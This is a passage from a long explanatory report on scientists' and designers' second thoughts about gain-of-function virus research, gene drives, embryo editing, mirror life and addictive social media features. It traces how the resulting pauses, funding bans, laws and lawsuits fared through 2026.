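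Such a pandemic might infect between a quarter and two-fifths of humanity and kill between 1% and 60% of those infected. On those assumptions, each laboratory-year would cause between 2,000 and 1.4 million deaths on average. That average combines a great many years with no deaths and a very rare year with many millions.

Fouchier replied in the same journal that records from other laboratories were of little use in judging his own, which had extra barriers, vaccinated staff and plans to isolate anyone exposed. He multiplied together the effects of these precautions and concluded that an escape leading to further spread would happen less than once in 33 billion years.

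Both calculations have weaknesses. Lipsitch and Inglesby relied on very few recorded infections, most of them with other microbes, and a virus that spread well between people might kill far fewer than 60% of those it infected. But Fouchier's figure is much less believable. His method works only if the precautions fail independently, but a single mistake can defeat several at once. When the CDC sent out H5N1 by accident, the recipients did not know it was in the tube, so they had no reason to take the precautions designed for it.

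Past outbreaks also suggest that this risk is real. The influenza strain that spread around the world in 1977 was nearly identical to strains from the 1950s, and many virologists think it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. In 2004, infections at a Beijing laboratory studying SARS led to nine cases and one death before health officials contained the outbreak.

Other estimates have not settled the matter. In 2012 Lynn Klotz and Edward Sylvester assumed a 0.3% yearly chance of escape from each of 42 laboratories, which implies an 80% chance of at least one escape within 13 years. But most escapes would not start a pandemic. NIH later paid the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific for a much longer study, which mainly compared the risks of different experiments because the data on human error were too poor to calculate a reliable overall probability. In 2016 the advisory board concluded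 that only a small subset of gain-of-function research needed extra oversight.

Defenders say the research helps officials judge which animal viruses are dangerous and choose vaccines before a pandemic begins. When H5N1 spread through American dairy herds in 2024, scientists could check its genes for warning signs that earlier experiments had helped identify. Critics reply that a virus can become transmissible in ways no experiment has found, and that safer studies could provide most of the same knowledge. The defenders have shown that the work produces useful information, but to justify the riskiest experiments they also need to show that it changed a major public health decision that other evidence would not have changed, and they have not done so.

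### From case-by-case review to COVID-19

NIH lifted the funding pause in December 2017. *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding* (2017) reported that proposals to make viruses more dangerous would instead go through an extra layer of review. The new framework was wider than the pause because it covered any pathogen likely to become capable of causing a pandemic. But NIH staff decided which proposals to refer to the health department's review committee, and by 2021 the committee had examined only three. Kawaoka and Fouchier each had a project approved.

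Three reviews in about four years could mean that very little work was dangerous, or that the screening process let too much through. The committee worked largely in private, so outsiders could not tell which.

COVID-19 turned this specialist dispute into a partisan one. NIH had funded the American nonprofit EcoHealth Alliance, which passed some of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology for research on bat coronaviruses. NIH staff had decided that the grant did not need the special review. In 2021 Anthony Fauci, who headed the NIH institute that awarded the grant, told Senator Rand Paul that NIH had not funded gain-of-function research in Wuhan. The dispute was partly over how to define the term. In 2024 Lawrence Tabak, NIH's principal deputy director, told Congress that NIH had funded such research in the generic sense, but not in the narrower sense that it regulated.

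Nobody has settled where the virus came from. A September 2026 Huxiu article presents both main views, that researchers may have engineered it and that the evidence points to wild or farmed animals. A laboratory accident could also have involved an unaltered natural virus. In January 2025 the Central Intelligence Agency favoured a research-related origin, with low confidence. Even without an answer, the policy argument changed, because many politicians and voters now thought it plausible that a laboratory accident had killed millions of people.

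The hostility has lasted. On 29 July 2026, the day after NIH announced the latest rules, Fauci invoked his constitutional right against self-incrimination and declined to answer dozens of questions from senators, according to AP's *Fauci repeatedly invokes the Fifth Amendment in a contentious Senate committee hearing* (2026). His silence is not evidence about where the virus came from.

### The rule in force in December 2026

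In May 2024 the Biden administration published a broader policy to replace the 2017 framework and earlier rules on dual-use research. It required researchers and their institutions to screen projects and write risk plans, which NIH had to approve before the riskiest work could begin or continue. The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but the day before, President Trump signed an executive order directing officials to revise or replace it within 120 days. The order also directed them to suspend, in the meantime, federally funded work that met a new definition of dangerous gain-of-function research.

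In June NIH ended support for such work in "countries of concern" and in countries without adequate oversight, suspended the rest, and refused to consider exceptions. The suspension covered 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis.

The replacement, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July and came more than ten months late. It sorts experiments by their likely results instead of by a fixed list of pathogens. It lists seven results, including greater transmissibility, resistance to treatment and the re-creation of an extinct pathogen. Federal agencies may not fund work that has a substantial risk of producing one of these and could seriously harm society. If a project only has the potential to do so, a single independent review body must first find that it falls outside the ban.

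Researchers must state in writing whether their proposals fall into either group. The review body may audit up to a quarter of the statements in which researchers report that a project falls into neither. A researcher or institution that violates the rules can lose current federal funding and become ineligible for life sciences grants for up to five years.

The NIH director, in NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), called the new policy the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research. That is fair, since the 2014 measure was a temporary pause, but much of the new system is not yet running. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept the flagged projects on hold until both the review body and detailed guidance exist. One passage of the policy gives agencies 120 days to issue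 guidance, until 17 November, and another gives them 180 days, until January 2027. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes, still described the work as paused on 24 November and included no such guidance from NIH, so the 2025 suspension still governs the flagged projects in practice.

Even some people who wanted stricter rules dislike this one. Lipsitch, now at Stanford, said that the policy could prove either too loose or too strict. The wording partly supports him. The opening passage rules out certain research "in any circumstance", while a footnote calls for officials to weigh the benefits for new medicines against the harm. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, said that the aim was to chill all research on infectious disease. Her claim about motive is hard to prove, but the tuberculosis projects are a good example of overreach. Tuberculosis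 spreads slowly and doctors can usually treat it, so it is an odd main target for a rule about catastrophic outbreaks.

The American Society for Microbiology warned that the policy would weaken the response to future outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer wanted the government to invest in safer facilities and training instead (CIDRAP, *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). Infectious disease experts expressed similar fears in *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (Martonicz, 2026). The policy exempts the development of essential medical products and allows faster review in an emergency, but neither provision helps scientists whose projects are already on hold.

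### Private and foreign laboratories

Like the NIH guidelines, the 2026 policy sets conditions on federal money, so it cannot bind a company or foundation that pays for its own experiments. According to a footnote in the policy, stopping all such research in the United States would require a new law.

The policy also requires any institution that receives federal life sciences money to look for dangerous gain-of-function work funded by others and report it every year, but the funding ban does not stop that work. Institutions with no federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar checks, though the policy warns that refusing may count against them if they later apply for federal money.

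A 2022 dispute at Boston University illustrated the gap in oversight. NIH officials learned from a preprint about an experiment with a modified coronavirus and said the university should have consulted them. The university replied that it had paid for the experiment itself and that local authorities had approved it. Scientists disagreed about whether the experiment counted as gain-of-function research.

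Anyone in the United States who possesses certain listed pathogens, including private laboratories, must register and follow federal security and safety rules, whoever funds their work. But those rules mostly govern how a laboratory keeps a pathogen, and require approval for only a few kinds of experiment.

American officials can refuse to fund research outside the United States, but they cannot forbid it. If Fouchier finds European money, the Dutch authorities decide what he may do. When the United States cuts off a foreign laboratory's funding, it also loses its right to set conditions there and to ask for records. Cutting off the money may still be sensible if the laboratory ignores the conditions anyway.

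### Did any of the researchers change their minds?

No leading gain-of-function researcher is known to have publicly renounced the work. Fouchier and Kawaoka defended their experiments during both pauses and resumed them afterwards. Ralph Baric, an American coronavirus researcher who had worked with the Wuhan institute, signed a letter in 2021 calling for both a natural and a laboratory origin of Covid-19 to be properly investigated. He has also criticised the institute's safety precautions, but he did not say his own research had been a mistake.

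Ian Lipkin, a Columbia University virologist known for identifying new viruses, came closest to a public reversal. In 2020 he co-wrote a paper arguing against a laboratory origin for COVID-19. The next year, after learning that the Wuhan institute had studied bat viruses at a low containment level, he told the journalist Donald McNeil, "My view has changed." Lipkin was not a leading gain-of-function researcher, and he was talking about the need to take the possibility of a laboratory accident seriously.

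Some scientists may have quietly dropped the work. Those who stayed had reason to defend it because their grants and reputations depended on it, but they may also have been right about its value. Their firmness is therefore weak evidence for or against the value of the research.

### Have the safeguards lasted?

| Measure | What it covered | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' pause (2012) | 39 signatories, with no list of projects | Ended by the researchers in 2013 |
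| Federal funding pause (2014) | 21 projects, ten later exempted | Lifted in 2017 |
| Review framework (2017) | Three projects reviewed by 2021 | Superseded in 2025 |
| Suspension under the executive order (2025) | 40 projects | Still in force |
| Federal funding ban (2026) | All federally funded life sciences research | In force, with NIH guidance still pending in late November |

The 2026 policy passes the first test of a durable safeguard because it is written down. It passes the second in principle, since agencies can withdraw funding, but they have not yet shown that they can apply its definitions consistently. It has not passed the third because it is less than five months old and rests mainly on an executive order, which the next president could revoke as easily as this one set aside the 2024 policy. Congress has put a narrower rule into law, which since 2022 has barred the health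 department from funding research on potential pandemic pathogens in countries of concern.

The policy meets only part of the fourth test. It binds federally funded scientists who think the fears are exaggerated, but it leaves out private and most foreign work. The NIH guidelines of 1976 have the same gap but have lasted fifty years, probably in part because scientists helped write them and NIH could relax them as evidence of safety accumulated. Nobody can collect such evidence about a rare pandemic, so each administration has had to choose its own level of caution.

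## Does it help when researchers object before anything is built?

Early objections help, but they have worked best where hardly anyone wanted to go ahead. The biologists who paused some gene splicing in 1974 already had a working method and colleagues eager to use it. Researchers in three other fields have since spoken up at an even earlier stage. Gene-drive researchers agreed on precautions for their laboratories. Biologists worried about editing human embryos failed to stop a Chinese scientist from doing it. Mirror life, which would be built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules, doesn't exist yet, and some of the scientists best placed to build it have stopped trying.

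### Kevin Esvelt and gene drives

A gene normally has a 50% chance of passing from a parent to each of its offspring. A gene drive raises that chance, which lets it spread through a wild population. According to *Gene drive technologies for ecosystem conservation* (2017), a drive linked to survival or fertility could shrink a population or wipe it out locally.

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist then at Harvard, realised in 2013 that the new gene-editing tool CRISPR could make gene drives practical in many species. They could, for example, make mosquitoes resistant to the malaria parasite. He and his colleagues published the idea in July 2014, before anyone had built such a drive. They also described ways to contain experiments and undo unwanted changes, and they asked for public discussion first. Ornes (2026) recalls in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* that, in an interview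 two years later, Esvelt questioned whether scientists were entitled to attempt work in which one mistake could affect everyone on Earth.

Publishing a warning also tells people what they could build. In this case secrecy would have achieved little, because two biologists in San Diego worked out the method independently and reported a gene drive in fruit flies in early 2015. They kept the flies in a secure laboratory but did not use the genetic safeguards that Esvelt's group had proposed. That August more than two dozen researchers, including Esvelt and both San Diego biologists, recommended that laboratories use at least two different kinds of barrier. A laboratory might use locked rooms and also split the drive into separate parts so that the drive cannot keep spreading by itself. Some laboratories adopted split drives, and others relied on geography. A London team, for example, studied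 an African malaria mosquito that cannot survive outdoors in Britain.

Esvelt later told Zimmer (2017) that he had made "an embarrassing mistake" in his original proposal by promoting gene drives as a way to remove invasive species that threaten native wildlife. A mathematical model he built with colleagues showed that, after a release, the altered genes might spread to places where the species is native. A drive against the possums that damage New Zealand's forests, for example, could reach Australia, where the same possums are native. In *Conservation Demands Safe Gene Drive*, Esvelt and Gemmell (2017) called for international discussion and for new designs with less risk of accidental spread. Esvelt's laboratory now works on drives that stay local.

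His regret came mostly from hindsight, since he learned of the danger from the later model, though "embarrassing" suggests he thought he should have seen it sooner. It was also easy to act on because nobody had released a drive. He could withdraw the proposal without asking a company to give up a product or a government to reverse a programme.

The containment rules that NIH added to its guidelines in 2024 come close to passing all four tests of a durable safeguard. They are written down, NIH can withhold money from institutions that break them, and they have outlasted one change of president. They also bind scientists who think Esvelt worries too much, if their institutions take NIH money for this kind of research. But the rules may soon change. The draft replacement in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) would move biosafety advice on gene drives to supplementary material and cover only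 laboratory research with a "known or potential risk to human health". A drive that might exterminate a harmless wild mouse could fall outside that definition, although Esvelt changed his mind because of the danger to wildlife.

### Jennifer Doudna, He Jiankui and edited children

Heritable gene editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, so that later generations inherit the change. Jennifer Doudna, one of the inventors of the gene-editing tool CRISPR, wrote in her 2017 memoir that she grew uneasy as other laboratories took it up. She once dreamed that a colleague asked her to explain it to someone who turned out to be Adolf Hitler.

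In January 2015 Doudna held a small meeting in Napa, California, whose participants included Paul Berg and David Baltimore, two signers of the 1974 letter on gene splicing. The group published an article that March strongly discouraging any attempt to make gene-edited children. A month later, Chinese researchers reported the first editing of human embryos, using embryos that could not have developed into babies. In December an international summit in Washington, which Baltimore chaired, said that going ahead with gene-edited children would be irresponsible until researchers had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed. The summit did not use the word "moratorium", though popular accounts often do, and it had no power to impose one.

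In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui said he had edited the genomes of twin girls to make them resistant to HIV. Foong (2025) notes in *Call for a 10-Year Moratorium on Heritable Human Genome Editing* that he spoke at the second summit in the series. The girls' father had HIV, but clinics already had a safe way to keep it from passing to a child, so the twins took on the risks of editing for very little benefit. A few American scientists had known or suspected what He was planning, and none went public. Chinese guidelines from 2003 already forbade implanting edited embryos but set no serious penalty. The authorities charged him with "illegal medical practices", and he served three years in prison, according to *A New Startup Wants to Edit Human Embryos*.

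In March 2019, eighteen scientists and ethicists, including Berg and CRISPR's co-inventor Emmanuelle Charpentier, called for a moratorium on making gene-edited children. They suggested that it last about five years. Each country could then decide for itself, but only after announcing its plans and consulting others. Doudna did not sign. She preferred strict regulation to a moratorium, which she thought offered no path to responsible use. Governments never agreed to a global halt.

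The pressure to go ahead has since grown. *Start-ups reignite debate over CRISPR embryo editing* (Palmgren, 2025) describes two companies, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, that planned to explore editing human embryos. Neither had disclosed which diseases it would target. Preventive's founder, Lucas Harrington, trained in Doudna's laboratory. Undark (2026) adds a third company, Bootstrap Bio, and reports that Manhattan Genomics shut down in March 2026. By September, Manhattan Genomics co-founder Cathy Tie was running another New York startup, Origin Genomics, which hopes to prove that the benefits of correcting disease genes in embryos outweigh the risks. Stein (2026) reports in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* that Origin was testing its technique on cells.

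Academic researchers are making progress too. In June, a Columbia University laboratory posted results from a more precise form of gene editing in human embryos. In *New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries*, Knoepfler (2026) called the work exciting but wanted a temporary moratorium on heritable use.

Three organisations that represent cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable human genome editing in May 2025, and repeated the call that November in ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025). They have a commercial reason as well as an ethical one, since a scandal over edited babies could damage the reputation of treatments that change only the patient. Smith and Hunt (2026), in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, argue that there is little medical need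 for embryo editing, that nobody has shown it to be safe, and that the ethical questions remain open.

The argument about need holds for most inherited diseases, because couples can usually have several embryos tested and choose an unaffected one, but it fails for the rare couple who can produce only affected embryos. The argument about safety still applies to them, because an error would affect every cell in the child, and perhaps the child's descendants.

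The proposed moratorium fails the durability tests because no government adopted it, but some national laws do much better. Since December 2015, the US Congress has used a clause in the Food and Drug Administration's budget to stop the agency from considering any trial that involves an embryo with a heritable change. Companies cannot lawfully run such a trial without the agency's permission, so the clause binds them too. Congress has renewed it under presidents of both parties, but it would lapse if left out of one budget. A House subcommittee dropped it in 2019, but the full committee restored it. China made implanting edited embryos a crime in an amendment that took effect in 2021.

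It is hard to give Doudna's warning much credit for these restrictions. The American clause followed warnings from her and others, but it also followed the Chinese embryo experiment, and some of the clause's supporters opposed embryo research anyway. China passed its criminal law only after He's experiment, years after the 2015 meetings. A European treaty that took effect in 1999, long before CRISPR, already banned heritable changes in the countries that had ratified it.

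### The scientists who turned against mirror life

Many of life's molecules could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. Living things overwhelmingly use one form of each, while a mirror organism would use the opposite forms throughout. RAND's *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (2026) confirms that nobody had made one by November 2026 and estimates that scientists might be able to make one in 10 to 30 years.

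In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest ambitious projects for the US National Science Foundation. Mirror bacteria were a favourite. "Everybody—everybody—thought this was cool", the biologist John Glass told Ornes. The foundation then awarded a grant to design and build mirror cells. Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* gives its value as $3 million, while *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) gives $4 million. Chinese and European funders paid for related work.

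The researchers closest to this technology were not the first to see its dangers, though they might have been expected to be. Chemists at Purdue University had briefly pointed out in 1992 that natural life might have no defence against an escaped mirror organism, but hardly anyone followed this up. Glass recalled that no immunologist or infectious disease specialist had been in the room in 2019. Esvelt revived the worry while Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, was paying him to study biological risks. In February 2022 he described his fears to David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, hoping to hear that he was wrong. Relman took the problem to other experts, who could not reassure him either.

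By late 2023 a larger group was trying to disprove the claim that mirror cells would threaten human existence. Kate Adamala, who had shared the 2019 grant, became convinced of the danger and said she was "embarrassed" that she had not raised it herself. Glass said he began "feeling ill" as he realised that his two decades of work could help make a catastrophe possible. Both were looking back on work that had harmed nobody, so their reactions mix regret with concern about future harm.

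In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), with a 299-page technical report. They feared that mirror bacteria could infect people, animals and plants because immune systems would fail to detect them, and could spread because natural predators would not attack them. They concluded that nobody should create mirror organisms without compelling evidence that these fears were wrong. Some of the signers had spent years working toward the technology, as two of them recall in Think Global Health.

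Sceptics have reasonable doubts. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, says in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (BBC Science Focus, 2026) that small mirror molecules have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies. He also thinks several common antibiotics would still work. Ting Zhu, who makes mirror molecules at Westlake University in China, told Ornes that mirror organisms are far beyond present science, and he opposes a broad halt to early research that might produce medicines.

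Perrin's evidence weakens any claim that disaster is certain, but an immune response to an injected fragment does not show that the body would detect a living infection in time. Timothy Hand, an immunologist, at first dismissed the danger because antibodies can recognise almost any shape. He changed his mind when he considered the earlier steps by which the body detects an invader. Mirror molecules may make useful drugs that last longer in the body, but chemists can make them without a living mirror cell, which is another reason for caution.

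The response has been quick for a danger that may be decades away. The Institut Pasteur held a conference in June 2025, and the US National Academies later ran a workshop. Participants at the 2025 Asilomar anniversary meeting signed an appeal against creating mirror life unless research convincingly rules out severe risks. Other bodies went further:

| Body | Response | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
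| Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and several other American funders | Refuse to pay for work aimed at creating mirror life | Their own grantees |
| UK Research and Innovation, the British public funder | Added mirror biology to its guidance on research open to misuse | Nobody, as to a ban |
| UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee | Recommended a precautionary global moratorium | Nobody |
| UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board | Warned in March 2026 that the ability to create mirror life is growing | Nobody |
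| US government | Barred federal funding for creating mirror organisms in July 2026 | Federally funded researchers |

Some of this activity is less independent than it looks. The National Academies say they held their workshop at the request of the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund. Some of the 38 signers co-founded that fund, and its backers include Coefficient Giving, which had paid for Esvelt's early work. The warning may still be right, but a long list of meetings is weaker evidence of agreement than it would be if each host had become worried separately.

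The American funding ban is the only government measure in the table with real force, and it appears in one footnote of the U.S. Government policy on gain-of-function research. Like the rest of that policy, it does not bind private laboratories, and the next president could revoke it. According to Huxiu, no government had banned the work by law as of September 2026.

### Few vested interests, but little proof

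Mirror life was easy to give up. *Biological risk from the mirror world*, a forum post from the time of the warning, calls it a minor and lightly funded subfield. No company sold mirror bacteria, and no patients were waiting for them. The scientists who stopped lost an exciting project but could keep their laboratories and most of their research. They stopped at the early stage of the Collingridge dilemma, when a technology is still easy to control.

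Embryo editing was also at an early stage in 2015, but couples who feared passing on a disease were already potential customers. It needed only a fertility clinic and a tool that thousands of laboratories were using, so one ambitious scientist could ignore everyone else. Nobody can yet build a mirror organism alone, so persuasion is more effective for now. The success of early warnings therefore depends heavily on demand for the technology and on how many people are able to go ahead.

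Scientists who object early also have little evidence of harm. After 1974, NIH could test the fears about gene splicing by feeding altered bacteria to mice. The equivalent test on a mirror bacterium would be unsafe because someone would have to make one first. Indirect tests are possible, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, is supporting experiments on how immune systems respond to mirror molecules and which antibiotics would still work against mirror bacteria. The results could strengthen or weaken the warning, so the experiments are worth doing before governments restrict a wide range of chemistry.

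It is harder to interest the public before anything is built. He Jiankui's experiment caused outrage because there were two real children, whereas mirror bacteria are still an idea. Sana Zakaria of RAND Europe told Ireland that many of the people she consults think it is too early to act and that scientists can regulate themselves, until she takes them through scenarios of how things could go wrong. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommends starting with a code of conduct and voluntary pledges, which could prepare the way for government action.

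Pledges could stop a clearly defined project now, but researchers still disagree about which earlier steps to forbid. Adamala would stop before anyone builds a mirror version of the machinery cells use to make proteins. Zhu wants to develop that machinery for medicines and thinks it is far from a living organism. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, suggests that researchers first agree not to do research aimed directly at mirror life and argue about the rest later. That would be a sensible start, but it would not stop someone from assembling mirror life from pieces other researchers had made for good reasons.

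Companies may later want to build mirror life. In Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, Glass imagines a drug company that promises to build it safely and keep it contained. Such a company would have investors, lawyers and perhaps patients on its side, so a legal ban would be much easier to pass before the company exists.

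## Did the regrets of social media's designers change the products?

The designers' regrets changed the products only a little. Most spoke out in 2017 or later, when about two billion people used Facebook and companies had built their advertising businesses on holding users' attention. The companies responded mainly with optional tools that hardly reduced use. Stricter limits came later, from regulators and from lawsuits that relied on the companies' internal documents, but American courts did not restrict infinite scroll, for which its inventor has repeatedly apologised.

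### What they built and what they said about it

Infinite scroll loads more content before the user reaches the bottom of a page. Aza Raskin designed it in 2006, at the consultancy Humanized, to save people from clicking through pages of results. He then promoted it to Twitter, Google and other companies as a more efficient interface. But the click had also given people a moment to stop. In NPR's *Why infinite scroll's inventor wants to kill his creation*, Raskin explains what went wrong by saying that "incentives eat intentions". He compares the feature to a wine glass that refills itself, so the drinker never reaches the bottom and never wonders whether to have another. He had to write software to curb his own scrolling.

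Raskin's estimates of the damage are less reliable than his account of the design. Shaked's *From nuclear fallout to emoji callouts* reports Raskin's calculation that infinite scroll wastes 200,000 human lifetimes a day. If a lifetime is 80 years, everyone on Earth would have to scroll for more than 17 hours a day. Masters of Scale's *I regret it* gives a later figure of half a million lifetimes a month. That is a little over two hours a day for each of five billion users, which is possible only if nearly all time on social media counts as wasted.

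Facebook launched the Like button in February 2009. Justin Rosenstein, one of its four designers, says in Vice's *The Secret Ways Social Media Is Built for Addiction* that he wanted "to make positivity the path of least resistance" and that it was "in a way" too successful. Likes arrive unpredictably, so people keep checking for them. Each like also helps the company predict what will hold a user's attention. By 2017 Rosenstein was calling likes "bright dings of pseudo-pleasure". The Guardian's *'Our minds can be hijacked'* (2017) reports that he had his assistant set up parental controls on his phone to stop him from downloading apps.

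Twitter users used to pass on a message by copying it by hand, which took some effort and a moment's thought. In 2009 Chris Wetherell's team built the retweet button, which reduced this to a tap or two. Small changes in effort can greatly affect how far a post spreads. If one reader in 100 shares a post with 200 new people, its audience doubles at every step, but if only one in 300 does so, the post soon dies out. Wetherell had hoped the button would help less prominent people to be heard. In BuzzFeed News' *How the Retweet Ruined the Internet*, he recalled watching a Twitter mob use it and thinking, "We might have just handed a 4-year-old a loaded weapon".

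These three voiced hindsight regret, but two former Facebook executives came closer to guilty regret in November 2017. Sean Parker, its first president, said the founders set out to consume as much of people's time and attention as possible by exploiting a weakness in human psychology. He said they understood this and "did it anyway". Chamath Palihapitiya, who had run the company's efforts to attract users, told a Stanford audience that he felt "tremendous guilt", and that he and his colleagues had half suspected something bad could happen. After Facebook objected, he wrote that he thought the company was a force for good.

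Parker's confession couldn't prove much about the products people were using in 2017. He had left his post in 2005, before Facebook had a news feed or a Like button. Palihapitiya had left in 2011, and Raskin never worked there. They could explain how the features worked and what the early employees had wanted, but they had not seen the company's later research on teenagers.

### Tristan Harris and the Center for Humane Technology

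Tristan Harris tried to change Google from the inside. In February 2013, as a product manager there, he sent some colleagues a slide presentation arguing that a few designers at a few companies were shaping how millions of people spent their attention, and that these designers had a duty to interrupt people less. The slides spread to thousands of employees. Google gave him a job working on design ethics, but Shaked calls the position hollow and says Harris left three years later without achieving any changes.

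In 2018 Harris, Raskin and others founded the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns for less manipulative design. Shaked lists three of its proposals. Users would sign a code of conduct, and entrepreneurs would meet in private "doubt clubs" to share misgivings about their products. The third and boldest would require a company to reapply for a licence each time its product passed a milestone, such as 100,000 or a million users, and account for the good and harm it had done so far. This would have partly addressed the Collingridge dilemma, because the early reviews would come while a product was still easy to change. But the plan needed a government to issue the licences, and the centre had no way to compel one.

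Harris's slogan, "time well spent", had more immediate success than any of these proposals. In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, used it to explain a major change to the news feed, which would favour posts that got people interacting with each other.

### What the companies changed

Google and Apple announced tools for tracking and limiting phone use in May and June 2018, and Facebook and Instagram added their own that August. Instagram also began telling users when they had seen all recent posts from the accounts they followed, which partly restored the stopping point that Raskin had removed. Harris's campaign probably helped, but Apple also faced pressure from two large shareholders, who had publicly asked it in January 2018 to give parents more control over children's phones.

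The tools have had modest effects at best. The economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song tested an app that let adults set their own daily limits, and found that it cut their use of social media and similar apps by about 16%. Weaker tools do much less. TikTok's default prompt after an hour reduced teenagers' average use from 108.5 minutes a day to 107, according to internal documents that journalists were able to read in 2024 because Kentucky's lawyers had redacted them badly.

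Arturo Béjar, a former Meta safety leader, explained in testimony in August 2026 that optional tools fail because most people will never switch them on. He compared them to an air bag that the driver has to turn on at the start of every trip. According to NPR's *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta* (2026), he called such features "designed to fail".

Companies also experimented with the Like and retweet buttons. Instagram began hiding like counts from some users in 2019. According to internal research that *The New York Times* reported in 2021, people then interacted less with posts and advertisements, but teenagers' social anxiety did not improve. Instagram restored the counts and gave everyone the option to hide them. Before the 2020 American election, Twitter encouraged people to add a comment when they shared a post. Sharing fell by 20%, but 45% of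 the added comments were a single word of approval, and Twitter ended the experiment in December.

These trials suggest that making posts harder to share can slow their spread, but that hiding a number such as the like count does little by itself for anxious teenagers. They also show that a company can easily reverse a change it made voluntarily.

### What Frances Haugen added

Haugen, the Facebook whistleblower, had worked on misinformation and other problems there. She copied tens of thousands of pages before she left in May 2021, and *The Wall Street Journal* began reporting on them that September. She supplied evidence of what the company's own researchers had found and what managers did about it. She had not designed the features and made no confession about them.

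Those researchers had written on a 2019 slide that Instagram made body image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook replied that this figure covered only girls who already had such problems, and that on 11 of the 12 issues in the survey, more of the girls who were struggling said Instagram helped than said it hurt. The correction was fair, and the survey was also weak evidence of cause because it asked teenagers what they thought had caused their feelings, but the slide did show that the company had been warned.

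Facebook promoted its 2018 ranking change with a regretful designer's slogan, "time well spent", but Haugen's documents also showed that the company's own researchers thought the change had made the product worse. The new formula gave a like one point and a long comment as many as 30. Staff later warned that this rewarded posts that made people angry, since anger produces comments. According to the *Journal*, Zuckerberg resisted some of their proposed fixes because he feared people would interact less.

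A court deciding whether a company was negligent or misled its customers needs to know what the company knew at the time, and the documents showed this in a way that the confessions did not. Several states began investigating Instagram's effect on children two months after the first articles, and dozens sued Meta, Facebook's parent company, in 2023. Lawsuits then forced Meta to hand over much more than Haugen had copied, including presentations that its staff wrote after she left.

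### Britain, Europe and Australia

Britain's children's design code took full effect in September 2021. It covers online services that children are likely to use, sets standards for how those services handle children's data, and discourages them from using that data to keep children online. That summer YouTube turned off autoplay by default for teenagers, and TikTok stopped sending them notifications late at night. Beeban Kidron, a film-maker and member of the House of Lords, had won the amendment that required the code. Parliament debated the amendment a month after Parker's confession. The confession may have helped, but Kidron had made a documentary about teenagers and the internet in 2013.

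Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 requires platforms to assess and reduce risks to children, including risks from their algorithms. The regulator, Ofcom, can fine them up to 10% of worldwide revenue. Much of the campaign's influence came from bereaved parents, above all the father of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old who died in 2017 after seeing large amounts of material about self-harm. Haugen testified to the parliamentary committee examining the bill, but the government had published the draft bill before she went public.

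The European Union's Digital Services Act comes closest to what Raskin asked for. It requires the largest platforms to reduce risks to users' wellbeing, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide revenue. In 2024 TikTok agreed to withdraw a scheme that gave users points for watching videos. In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations broke the law, and suggested that TikTok would have to change its basic design. TikTok could contest this before any final decision. The Commission reasoned much as Raskin did about people scrolling on autopilot, but it cited TikTok's own data, scientific research and interviews with experts.

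Australia's rule has little to do with design. Since 10 December 2025, major platforms have had to take reasonable steps to keep people under 16 from holding accounts, or face fines of up to A$49.5 million. The push came from parents, newspapers and politicians, and from *The Anxious Generation* (2024) by the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt, an outside critic. Raskin has welcomed such bans, but they leave the features unchanged for everyone else.

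### The American trials of 2026

Section 230, a provision of American law, protects platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post, so lawyers sued over design instead. This approach fits what the regretful designers had been saying, but the precedent that allowed it came from a separate dispute over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed. In 2021 a federal appeals court let parents sue Snapchat over the filter after their sons died in a high-speed car crash.

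In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in designing features such as infinite scroll and autoplay, and awarded the plaintiffs $6 million, Scientific American reports. The case concerned a young woman who said she had become addicted to social media as a child. Jurors did not find Zuckerberg credible, according to Law360's *How A Texas Pastor Beat Mark Zuckerberg In Landmark Trial*, and his testimony seems to have hurt the defence. The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict. Meta appealed in July, and YouTube followed within days, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

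On 26 February, Raskin told the jury in New Mexico's case against Meta that he had fallen prey to his own invention even though he understood the psychology behind it (Swift, 2026, *'Infinite scroll' inventor tells N.M. Meta jury he fell prey*). A month later the jury found that Meta had violated the state's consumer protection law 75,000 times and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each violation, or $375 million in all.

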